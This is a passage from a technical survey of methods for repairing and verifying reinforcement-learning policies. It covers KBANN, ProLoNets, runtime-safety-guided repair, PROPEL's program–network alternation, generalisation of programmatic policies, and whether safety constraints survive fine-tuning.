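A program can output an action for every state, but that action may be wrong. Early versions of the network reach states that P′ never reaches, and the tests or proof used to check P′ may not cover them. In the earlier worked example, the repaired CartPole tree satisfied all three of the engineer's corrections but still let the cart run off the track, and DAgger would train the network to copy that fault.

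### Repairs that the data do not show

A network can imitate the repaired program P′ well overall and still miss a small repair. If the repair changes the action in 1 per cent of the recorded states, a network that learns none of it can still match P′ in the other 99 per cent. The loss is an average over the states, so learning the repair lowers it only slightly. An engineer who still has the old program can look for states where the two programs disagree and add more of them to the training data.

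The Pong edit, which replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, is a harder case because the two heights are almost interchangeable in ordinary games. A network trained to imitate the corrected program in such games could rely on either height and have almost no training error. DAgger would not help, because the learner's own games would show the same correlation. The training data would have to include games in which the opponent stands still, or the network's inputs would have to exclude the opponent's height.

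### Writing rules into the initial weights

Rules can also be put into a network without imitation. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, set the initial weights directly from the rules. For the rule "A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false", their method, KBANN, creates a unit for A and gives the connections from B, C and D a weight of 4 and the connection from E a weight of −4. The unit's threshold is 4(P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Here P is 3, so the threshold is 10.

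If all four conditions hold, the unit's input is 12, which is 2 above the threshold. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this difference of 2 into an activation of 0.88. If one condition fails, the input drops to 8 and the activation to 0.12. KBANN also adds connections with weights close to zero, so that the network can learn conditions that the rules left out. Before training, the network classifies examples as the rules do.

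Even poor rules can help. In one test, the task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The rules rejected all 106 examples, although half were promoters. After training, the network classified new sequences better than a wide range of other methods.

Towell and Shavlik wanted training to revise the rules, but someone who has just repaired a program will want to keep the repair. They describe an optional penalty for moving weights away from their initial values, which might help preserve the repair. They proposed it mainly to keep trained networks interpretable and did not use it in these experiments.

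Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to control. Their networks, called ProLoNets, have the structure of a decision tree, but each test gives a value between 0 and 1:

D = σ(α(w·s − c)),

where w selects or weights the state variables, c is the threshold and α controls how sharp the test is. The network multiplies these values along each path to a leaf and uses the results to weight the leaves' actions.

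The paper's example is the CartPole rule "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". With α = 1, a cart at x = 2 gives D = σ(2) = 0.88, so the network moves left with probability 0.88. The general description of the method includes a final softmax, which the example omits. Applying it would lower the probability to 0.68.

Even without that step, the translation can be very imprecise. At x = 0.1, the same network moves left with a probability of only 0.52. A rule that tests whether the pole leans right would give a probability of at most σ(0.21), or about 0.55, because the pole's angle stays below 0.21 radians. A larger α brings the network closer to the original tree, but it also flattens the gradient everywhere except near the threshold. Silva and Gombolay started with α = 1 in every task and adjusted it during training, since some uncertainty makes the network explore.

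They compared ProLoNets with LOKI, a method that first imitates an oracle and then switches to reinforcement learning. Both used the same hand-written rules. In a StarCraft II mini-game about finding and defeating enemy units, LOKI matched the rules but did not improve on them, while the ProLoNet scored higher than both. In the full game, LOKI won no games. The ProLoNet won every game against the two easiest built-in opponents, and its win rate against the "hard" opponent rose from 10.7 per cent before training to 26 per cent afterwards.

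The result for the full game is hard to interpret, though it looks like strong evidence against imitation. The methods that won no games apparently include the hand-written rules themselves, so even a perfect imitation could have lost every game. The ProLoNet also had a different architecture from the imitating network. The rules mattered much less on CartPole, where a ProLoNet initialized with them earned only 12 per cent more reward than one with random initial weights.

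A good reason to repair a program before writing it into a network is that mistakes in the rules can have lasting effects. When Silva and Gombolay randomly reversed about 5 per cent of the initial weights, thresholds and leaf values, the average reward in the mini-game fell from 8,900 to 5,100, even though training could in principle have corrected the errors.

ProLoNets need discrete actions and inputs with a clear meaning. Building one from a repaired program also discards the original network, including any useful behaviour that the extracted program did not capture. MORL has the same drawback because it trains each clone from random weights.

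### Correcting the original network

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) retrains the faulty network without extracting a program. The corrections come from a safety controller that runs alongside the network and can override it. The method needs the network's weights, but not its original training data or reward function.

At each step, the safety controller uses a model of the system to simulate the network several steps ahead. If the simulated run stays safe, the controller takes the network's action. Otherwise, a solver checks whether any safe continuation exists after that action. If none does, the controller looks for a different action that allows one.

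This arrangement makes the system safer, but frequent switching can make its movements jerky, and the solver is slow. In a driving experiment, the network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action and the solver took 0.39 seconds, 13 times the interval between actions. A network that rarely needs correction would avoid both problems.

Zhou and colleagues define policy repair as a search for such a network. Their printed formula minimises how often the network's action agrees with the safety controller's final choice. They evidently meant to maximise agreement, because minimising it would select a network that always needs correction.

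The paper's simplest method, naive policy repair, runs the network together with the safety controller and records every state and final action. It then trains the network on all the records so far and repeats until the controller stops intervening or the method reaches a maximum number of rounds. This is similar to DAgger, except that the controller overrides unsafe actions during data collection. A round without interventions is evidence that the network is safe but doesn't prove it.

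The weakness of naive repair is that the safety controller ignores how well the network does its task. Zhou and colleagues show that its interventions add an expected cost of at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2,

where H is the length of a run, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. The proof assumes that the original network was optimal for its task. The last term grows with the square of H, so repeated interventions could be very expensive. For H = 100, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost once about 2 per cent of runs have three or more interventions.

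The bound applies to the original network combined with the safety controller, not to a repaired network. It still matters for naive repair, because a network that imitated the combination perfectly would have the same loss of performance.

Minimal-deviation repair tries to find the safe network that acts most like the original one. The difficulty is that similarity depends on the network's weights, while safety depends on the states the system reaches. Zhou and colleagues connect the two by editing recorded runs:

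1. Naive repair produces a safe network and a set of safe runs.
2. An optimiser slightly changes the states and actions in these runs to bring the current network's behaviour closer to the original network's. The edited runs must stay safe and follow a linear approximation of the dynamics.
3. The network trains on the edited runs.
4. Naive repair corrects any new violations, and the process repeats until the difference from the original network stops shrinking.

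The edited runs show roughly what the original network would have done if it had been safe.

One test was Mountaincar, in which a car with a weak engine must climb out of a valley. Zhou and colleagues also required the car to reach the top at a velocity of no more than 0.02. The original network took an average of 83.8 steps but arrived too fast. Naive repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, while minimal-deviation repair raised it to only 84.9 and met the velocity requirement in every run without help from the safety controller.

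The driving test used CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. The network had learned from a person driving at 8 metres per second in the middle of the lane. Zhou and colleagues then placed a frictionless patch, like a sheet of ice, in a roundabout. A car that left its lane had to return within five seconds. The original network failed to do this. Naive repair found a safe network after five rounds, and minimal-deviation repair ran for another 25.

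| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-deviation repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Naive repair copied much of the safety controller's hesitant driving, including a sharp drop in speed. Minimal-deviation repair did better than the other two safe options on all four measures, even though the safety controller relied on a simplified model of the car.

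The networks differed most clearly when Zhou and colleagues removed the ice. The naively repaired network still steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The researchers suggest that it had overfitted. The state included the car's position, so the network may have learned to turn at a particular place instead of in response to a skid. The network from minimal-deviation repair stayed in the middle of the lane, but the researchers did not report a test with the ice somewhere else, so it is unclear whether this network had learned to handle skids in general.

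A repaired program could take the place of the safety controller. The verified programs that Zhu and colleagues used as shields, for instance, already replace a network's unsafe actions as it runs. Training the network on those replacements would preserve more of its own behaviour than training a new network to imitate the program's whole policy.

### Repairing demonstrations before training

Sometimes the examples break the specification. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) correct such examples before a policy learns from them. They write the specification as a temporal behaviour tree, which combines smaller requirements in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. One of their specifications requires a robot to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding collisions.

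For each demonstration that violates the specification, a solver looks for a new sequence of states that satisfies it, follows an approximate model of the robot's motion and minimises

Σₜ d(sₜ, s′ₜ),

the total distance between the original states and the repaired ones. If a path crosses an obstacle, for example, the repaired path should go around it and otherwise stay close to the original. The exact problem can be very hard to solve, so where possible the method first fixes some of the choices, such as which goals to reach and when. Each repair took less than three seconds in the robot navigation tasks.

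Puranic and colleagues do not clone the repaired demonstrations. Instead, they use the robot's positions in them to guide reinforcement learning. A potential function F gives a higher value to positions near a repaired path and a lower one to positions far from all of them. When the robot moves from position p to p′, it receives the extra reward

γF(p′) − F(p).

Adding a reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal, so a bad repair may slow learning but does not change its goal. For the same reason, even a good repair does not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the specification. Because F uses only positions, the method can also train a robot that steers differently from the one in the motion model.

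In a task with one robot, the new method and a baseline with an expert-designed reward both reached the goal in all 100 test episodes. They had similar rates of contact with obstacles, and the new method learned only slightly faster. With two robots, both methods always succeeded, but the new method had a 47 per cent lower cost rate from obstacles.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the repairs, because the new method also used a different basic reward, which measured how well the robot satisfied the specification. Puranic and colleagues did not report results for the same method with unrepaired demonstrations. They also point out that F does not depend on where the obstacles are in the current episode, so a repaired path that was safe in one layout may conflict with another.

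## Alternating between program search and gradient descent

VIPER and NDPS extract a program only after the network has finished training. By then the network may follow a policy that the programming language cannot express, so the extracted program performs worse. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le, Yue and Chaudhuri) presents PROPEL, which alternates between the network and a program during training so that the network stays close to what a program can imitate. π-PRL instead represents policies in a differentiable language and trains them directly by policy gradient, which also avoids the problem. *Can You Improve My Code?* lists π-PRL among the methods that do not use an oracle.

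### One round of PROPEL

PROPEL combines the current program π with a neural network f in a mixed policy h:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, limits the network's influence. If the program sets the steering to 0.20, the network outputs 0.10 and λ is 0.5, the car steers by 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. This addition only makes sense for continuous actions.

The update step holds the program fixed and improves the network. The network starts from random weights, and PROPEL repeats the gradient step

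f ← f − ηλ∇J(π + λf),

where J is the expected cost and η the step size. The gradient passes only through the network, so the program can contain hard thresholds and if-else branches.

The projection step uses DAgger, with h as the oracle, to turn the mixed policy back into a program. The search can use the methods of NDPS or VIPER. PROPEL also keeps the states from earlier projections and relabels them with the current h, which saves simulation time.

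The new program replaces the old one, and PROPEL discards the network. After T rounds, PROPEL returns the latest program. It can start from a hand-written program or from a trained network, which it first projects to a program. VIPER and NDPS correspond to that initial projection with no rounds after it.

Verma, Le and colleagues describe this as a form of mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods for problems with constraints. In the simplest version, each gradient step may leave the permitted set, and a projection then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. Here the points are policies, and the permitted ones are those the language can express.

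### A worked example

Suppose a room is always either 1° or 2° too cold, and a program sets the heater's power to k times that difference. The ideal power is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so no single value of k is right for both. Mistakes in the first case cost four times as much:

J = ½[4(a₁ − 3)² + (a₂ − 4)²],

where a₁ and a₂ are the two power settings. The program starts with k = 1. For simplicity, the network can output any number in each case and starts at zero, and both η and λ are 0.5.

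At the program's settings of 1 and 2, the derivatives of J are −8 and −2. One gradient step multiplies them by −ηλ = −0.25, so the network's outputs become 2 and 0.5. The mixed policy adds half of each output to the corresponding program setting, which gives 2 and 2.25. Projection then finds the k that minimises (k − 2)² + (2k − 2.25)², which is 1.3.

| Policy | Power at 1° | Power at 2° | Cost |
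|---|---|---|---|
| Program, k = 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Mixed policy after the update | 2 | 2.25 | 3.53 |
| Program after projection, k = 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.76 |

Projection undoes about half of the improvement, but the new program is still better than the old one. Each further round reduces the remaining distance to k = 2.5 by a fifth. The program with k = 2.5 is the best in this language and has a cost of 1.

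Extracting a program once from the ideal policy would give k = 2.2 and a cost of 1.36, because the projection treats both errors as equally serious. PROPEL overtakes this result in the eighth round. Its gradient steps are larger where mistakes are expensive, so the repeated small updates gradually correct for the crude projection. (Weighting the projection itself by the cost of mistakes, which is the idea behind VIPER, would also give 2.5 here.)

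The advantage depends on stopping each update early. If the network trained until it could not improve further, the mixed policy would be ideal in every round and every projection would return 2.2, so alternating would achieve no more than a single extraction.

### The regret bound

The main theorem compares the programs from T rounds with π*, the best program in the language:

E[(1/T) Σₜ J(πₜ)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β).

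The left side is the expected regret, the average extra cost of PROPEL's programs. On the right, σ measures the random noise in the gradient estimates, and β measures their systematic error. The projection error ε is the distance between the program the search finds and the best imitation of h in the language. The O notation leaves out constant factors.

More rounds reduce only the 1/T term. With ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.14 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.1. Beyond some point, a better program search therefore helps more than extra rounds. However, the errors do not accumulate from round to round, unlike in some other analyses of this kind.

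Regret can be low even when the distillation gap is large. If the language is poor, even π* may perform much worse than a network, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also concerns the average over all rounds, whereas PROPEL returns the last program. Testing every program and keeping the best would bring the method closer to the theory.

The complete bound shows how the step size matters. When squared differences measure the distance between policies, it is

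D²/(ηT) + εD/η + η(σ² + G²) + βD,

where D is the largest distance between two programs and G limits how fast the cost changes as the policy changes. Small steps make the first two terms large, because progress is slow and each projection can undo much of it. Large steps amplify the noise.

Verma, Le and colleagues derive a separate bound for the mixed policy, λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L², again up to constants, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. This bound is smallest at λ = 0, where the network would have no influence and the program would never improve. Their proof contains another term, proportional to G²√(1/T + ε)/(λσ), which grows as λ shrinks, but the final formula omits it and so can't guide the choice of a very small λ.

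### Is the cost convex?

The proofs assume that J is convex over the space of policies, which means that the cost of the average of two policies is never higher than the average of their costs. This holds for the heater but not for many control problems. If a car is heading for an obstacle, steering left or right may be equally safe, but averaging the two sends the car straight into it. This example applies directly to PROPEL because it adds steering commands together.

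The problem also arises outside car control. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the expected return can be non-concave, which makes the equivalent cost non-convex, even when the policy just stores a probability for each action in each state. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a small example in which gradient descent moves toward a bad local minimum even though the policy class contains the optimum.

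Verma, Le and colleagues treat policies as functions rather than lists of weights, which removes one source of non-convexity. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) notes that working with functions avoids the complications caused by the structure of a network or a tree, but that the cost function may still be non-convex.

The set of programs must be convex too. The average of two programs with one threshold each usually has two thresholds, so it may fall outside the language. Verma, Le and colleagues suggest allowing random combinations of programs. If a policy picks one program at random for a whole run, its expected cost is exactly the weighted average of the programs' costs. However, a random combination is harder to read than a single program, and their algorithm returns a single program. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the policy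 picks again at every step, the return need not be concave in the mixing weights.

The smoothness assumption behind the bound for the mixed policy is also doubtful in racing, because a tiny change in steering can determine whether a car clips a wall. Even if every assumption holds, σ can grow exponentially with the length of the run in the worst case, which would make the bound too loose to use.

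PROPEL may still work. Gradient methods often succeed on non-convex problems, and for linear systems with quadratic costs they provably reach the best linear policy. But the theorem does not guarantee that PROPEL will find a good racing program, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

### Racing results

Verma, Le and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, with 25 random seeds per track. For the update step they used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, because PPO and TRPO had failed to learn these tracks. One version of PROPEL searched for programs made of PID controllers, as NDPS does. The other searched for regression trees, which output numbers, whereas VIPER's trees usually choose among fixed actions. Both versions started from a slow hand-written PID controller.

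Each policy drove a three-lap race. The table gives the median best lap time in seconds over all seeds, followed in brackets by the share of seeds that crashed. A dash means more than half of the seeds crashed. The last two rows come from a separate experiment in which PROPEL started from networks trained by DDPG.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
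| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| NDPS | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |
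| PROPEL program, DDPG start | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL tree, DDPG start | 78 (16%) | 85 (4%) | – (56%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than those from NDPS on the three tracks both could finish, and they crashed much less often. PROPEL's trees were likewise faster than VIPER's and crashed much less often, though on Aalborg they were faster by less than a second. NDPS and VIPER have the same crash rates as DDPG, presumably because programs that imitate a network also reproduce its crashes.

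The hand-written controller makes these comparisons hard to interpret. It never crashed on any track, so PROPEL began with a policy that could already finish the race, while DDPG had to learn to drive from scratch. A fairer baseline would have added a network to the same controller and trained it without projecting back to a program, but the table doesn't include one. One of the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), asked for comparisons with earlier methods based on mirror descent.

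PROPEL also lost some of the original controller's safety. Between 4 and 36 per cent of seeds produced a policy that crashed, although the original never did. The method minimises expected cost and does not require a new program to keep the good properties of the old one.

The runs that started from DDPG networks are a better test of the alternation, because NDPS and VIPER also started from such networks. PROPEL's programs were 10 to 15 per cent faster than NDPS's on the first three tracks. They crashed less often on G-Track and E-Road but slightly more often on Aalborg. PROPEL's trees did better than VIPER's on the two easiest tracks but worse on Aalborg, where more than half of PROPEL's crashed.

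On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, PROPEL with a DDPG start had the same crash rates as DDPG. This matters for debugging, which usually starts from an already trained network. PROPEL could improve a network's policy when the network drove reasonably well, but on the hard tracks it apparently could not fix one that had failed to learn, and the missing driving ability came from the hand-written controller instead.

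### The gap on two simpler tasks

Results on MountainCar and Pendulum, two classic control problems, provide stronger evidence that the alternation narrows the distillation gap, because the hand-written controllers were poor at both and gave PROPEL little head start. The scores are averages over 25 seeds, and higher is better.

| Policy | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.6 | −876 |
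| DDPG network | 97.2 | −133 |
| NDPS | 67.0 | −436 |
| VIPER | 64.9 | −394 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −188 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139 |

On MountainCar, the NDPS program scored 30 points below the network, while PROPEL's program scored less than 2 points below it. On Pendulum, PROPEL reduced the gap from about 300 points to 55, and for trees from about 260 to 6. So in each case the language contained a good program that a single extraction had missed. This fits the heater example, where the program that best imitated the ideal policy was not the one that performed best.

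### A proof about acceleration

One of PROPEL's racing programs controls acceleration in the same way as the NDPS program, with slightly different numbers. Its target engine speed is 0.45 when the car is very close to the middle of the track and 0.39 elsewhere.

Verma, Le and colleagues used the solver Z3 to prove that the acceleration command changes smoothly. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.003, the last two acceleration commands differ by less than 0.63. The proof took 0.49 seconds. The switch between targets alone can shift the command by 3.54 × 0.06, or about 0.21, which is about a third of the permitted change.

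The speed of the proof shows that the program is easy to analyse. Like the similar proof for the NDPS program, the proof doesn't rule out a crash.

### Do programs generalise better?

Verma, Le and colleagues also ran each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on, for a total of 20 combinations of training and test track. PROPEL's programs finished in 10 of them, its trees in 5 and the DDPG networks in 2. In each method's remaining combinations, the car crashed with more than half of the random seeds.

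Most of the networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 could not complete even their own track, so part of this difference has little to do with generalisation. Without those two training tracks, the programs finished in 5 of the remaining 12 combinations, the trees in 3 and the networks in 2.

The programs also drove slowly on new tracks. A program trained on Aalborg took 201 seconds for a lap of G-Track, while a network trained on Aalborg took 91. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that low speed was the real reason why programs coped better with unfamiliar bends. They tested this by training networks to drive more cautiously. The reward at each step was

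βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre. Changing β from 1 to 0.5 halves the reward for moving forward but leaves both penalties as they were. The table compares the cautious networks with the NDPS programs and networks from the 2018 paper. Lap times are in minutes and seconds.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Cautious networks that finished |
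|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

The original networks crashed on every new track, but most of the cautious networks finished. On Ruudskogen, the cautious networks were also half a minute faster than the program. A network can therefore generalise on these tracks, and the earlier comparison partly measured the behaviour that the reward encouraged.

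The result is weaker evidence that networks are equally reliable. Most of the cautious networks never learned their training track, and Rajabpour and colleagues tested only those that did. The perfect record on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen comes from just four networks. They also did not run PROPEL, and they took the NDPS figures from the 2018 paper, which used three models.

They conjecture that programs from NDPS and PROPEL would also stop generalising if the search made them faster on their training tracks. PROPEL's results partly support this, since its trees were faster than its programs and finished on fewer new tracks. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because PROPEL's trees and the DDPG networks had almost the same median lap time on G-Track, yet the trees could then drive E-Road and the networks crashed there.

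In the Karel grid world, the decisive factor was the network's input. Earlier experiments had compared programs from LEAPS with networks that saw the entire grid or had a more complicated memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, and its own last action. They trained it on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and tested it on 100×100 grids.

| Task on the large grid | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with local view |
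|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A local view makes it easy to learn rules such as "follow the wall on the right", which work in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can learn patterns that only occur on small grids.

The third test, in which a car must leave a parking space, had no clear winner. It compared networks with programs in the form of state machines. When the researchers reduced the gap between the parked cars for testing, the networks' success rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent and the programs' from 26 to 16 per cent. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the networks did.

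Rajabpour and colleagues then proposed a task that should favour programs, a maze with wide corridors that an agent needs memory to navigate. A system that uses a language model to evolve Python code found breadth-first search, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and solved every maze. The networks scored about 0.1 out of 1 on average. But the Python program reads the positions of the goal and every wall, while they describe a task in which the agent senses only the cells around it. The experiment therefore has much the same weakness they had found in earlier work, because it changes both the type of policy and the information available to it.

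A revised version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (OOD means "out of distribution"), explains the results with two conditions. A type of policy can generalise to new situations if it can express a solution that generalises and the learning algorithm can find it. Both programs and networks met the first condition on the racing and Karel tasks, and changes to the reward or the input helped the networks meet the second. Better generalisation is therefore a doubtful reason to turn a network into a program. The stronger reasons are that people can read the program and solvers can check it.

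### How PROPEL differs from MORL

PROPEL and MORL both alternate between a network and a program, but PROPEL requires the policy to be expressible in a language, while MORL requires it to meet a specification or to lose a known fault. A policy can satisfy one requirement and not the other. For example, the Pong program that tested the opponent's height was valid in the language, so nothing in PROPEL would favor changing it unless the fault raised the cost during training.

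Finding the smallest repair that meets a specification is also a kind of projection, since it selects the nearest policy in a permitted set. PROPEL measures distance by comparing actions, while a repair method usually counts or measures changes to the program. A small edit to a tree can change its action in many states, so a repair may undo much more of the network's learning than its size suggests.

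PROPEL avoids the loss of performance in MORL's cloning step because the program remains part of the mixed policy. If the network outputs zero, the mixed policy does exactly what the program does, so the network only has to learn the difference. MORL could do the same with a repaired program, at least for continuous actions, but each round would then produce a program and a network that must run together.

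The loops also end differently. PROPEL finishes each round with the projection, so the policy it returns is always a program in the chosen language. The next round can still undo a repair to that program, because the update can outweigh the repair and the projection fits a new program to the resulting actions. REVEL guards against this by projecting only onto programs it can prove safe. MORL finishes with cloning and fine-tuning, so its final network needs a separate check against the specification, even if a solver has proved the repaired program correct.

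## Whether constraints survive retraining

A constraint on the repaired program can be lost during cloning or during later fine-tuning, and MORL's experiment did not test for either loss. If the clone meets a constraint, it will still meet it after fine-tuning as long as the weights change little enough, but ordinary fine-tuning does not limit that change.

### Program, clone and fine-tuned network

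A rule for CartPole might require the controller to push right whenever the pole leans right by at least 0.1 radians and is not swinging back. A decision tree that tests this condition first, and pushes right when it holds, obeys the rule in every state, and anyone can confirm this by reading the tree.

The usual evidence that a network imitating the tree follows the rule is that it pushed right in the sampled states where the rule applies. Training can leave errors, as the drop in score of MORL's Intermediate clone shows, so the proof about the tree does not guarantee that the network will push right even in those states.

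Even if the network follows the rule at every sample, it could still break it in the states between them. To rule this out, an engineer has to know how quickly the network's preference can change from one state to another. Suppose the network's score for "right" exceeds its score for "left" by at least 2 in every sample, and this difference changes by at most 30 per unit of distance in the state space. If no state in the region is more than 0.05 from a sample, the difference is at least 2 − 30 × 0.05 = 0.5 throughout, and the rule holds. With cart velocities between −1 and 1 and angular velocities up to 1, an even grid this dense needs about 230,000 samples. That is feasible for four variables, but each additional variable multiplies the number. Samples from recorded runs are also far less evenly spread than a grid, because a good policy keeps the pole nearly upright most of the time.

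Fine-tuning then changes the weights, so the results of all these tests are not guaranteed to hold for the fine-tuned network. A formal proof about the clone would not be guaranteed to hold for it either.

### The margin condition

A proof about the clone can still be useful if fine-tuning changes the network only slightly. Let the lead be the network's score for the required action minus its highest score for any other action. Suppose the lead is at least m throughout the region where the rule applies, and a weight change of size d shifts it by at most L times d in any of those states. After the change, the lead is at least m − Ld, so the network still picks the required action as long as

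Ld < m.

The simplest case is a network without hidden layers, whose lead for "right" is w₁θ + w₂ω + b. Let the weights be w₁ = 10, w₂ = 1 and b = 0, and let the rule apply for θ from 0.1 to 0.2095 and ω from 0 to 1. The smallest lead is 1, at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0. A weight change of length d shifts the lead by at most d√(θ² + ω² + 1), which is never more than 1.43d in this region. The rule therefore still holds after any weight change shorter than about 0.70.

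The rule may also survive much larger changes to the weights. Raising w₁ from 10 to 20 is a change of length 10, yet the network then satisfies the rule by a wider margin. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the worst possible direction of change.

In a network with several layers, later layers can amplify a change in an early one. The bound L must also hold for every set of weights within distance d. The provable L may therefore be far larger than the real effect of changing the weights, which leaves little room for learning.

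The condition assumes that the network always takes the action with the highest score. If it samples actions from a softmax instead, a lead of 1 still leaves a 27 per cent chance of pushing the wrong way. The condition also protects only rules about single actions. To protect a property of a whole run, such as "the pole never passes 12°", an engineer would first have to turn it into a rule about actions, for example "always choose an action that keeps the next state inside the inductive invariant".

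### Why a limit on average change is too weak

TRPO, which MORL used for fine-tuning, limits only the average change in the policy over the states it visits. It measures the change in each state by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all actions, where p is the action's old probability and q is its new one.

Suppose the average divergence may not exceed 0.01, and the policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in the region where the rule applies. If the policy does not change elsewhere, the divergence in that region can reach 0.01/0.001 = 10.

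A much smaller divergence is enough to reverse the policy. If the probability of the required action falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, the divergence is about 4.5. This adds 0.0045 to the average over all states, less than half the limit for a single update. The limit has no effect in states that the sampled runs never reach. PPO's clipping has no effect there either, because it applies only to sampled states and actions.

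A successful repair can make fine-tuning more likely to undo it. A policy that corrects small leans early will seldom let the pole lean far, so fine-tuning collects few examples from the states where the rule matters most. Because the network uses the same weights in all states, an update that improves its behaviour near upright can also change what it does at 0.15 radians.

### When the reward works against the repair

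In CartPole, breaking the rule usually makes the pole fall and lowers the score, so fine-tuning should tend to restore the rule if cloning has damaged it. In Seaquest, the edited program surfaces without firing, but the reward comes from shooting. If someone trained a network on the edited program and then fine-tuned it with the original reward, the fine-tuning would probably remove the repair. A fault caused by the reward is likely to return unless the reward is changed too.

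A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the repaired weights. With penalty strength c, a change of size d costs cd²/2. If the reward rises by g per unit of change in some direction, the best compromise lies at

d = g/c.

The margin condition then holds only if c is greater than gL/m. In the small network above, with g = 10, c would have to exceed 14.3. Engineers seldom know g in advance, and a very large c would also prevent useful learning. A penalty for disagreeing with the repaired program is also weak in rarely visited regions if it averages over visited states, because disagreement there adds little to the average.

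Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, raise the same objection to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on weight changes that is strongest for the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. They trained networks to be safe on one task and then fine-tuned them with PPO on another. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids bad ones. In the second task, the holes or apples were in different places. The table shows how safe the networks were on the first task after fine-tuning, averaged over ten seeds. A critical state is one in which at least one action is unsafe.

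| Task | Fine-tuning method | Critical states with a safe choice | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | PPO | 88% | 10% |
| Frozen Lake | PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | PPO | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | PPO with EWC | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

In Frozen Lake, plain PPO kept the right behaviour in 88 per cent of critical states, yet 90 per cent of runs ended in a hole, presumably because the agent's usual route passed through a critical state where it had lost that behaviour. In Poisoned Apple, the networks had also lost some of their safe behaviour, but no run exposed the loss, so an engineer who only watched test runs would have concluded that the constraint had survived.

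MORL fine-tunes on the original task. Moving the hazards is a harsher test, so these figures may overstate the risk for MORL, but they do show that a penalty can fail even on a grid of 16 cells.

### Keeping every update inside a proven region

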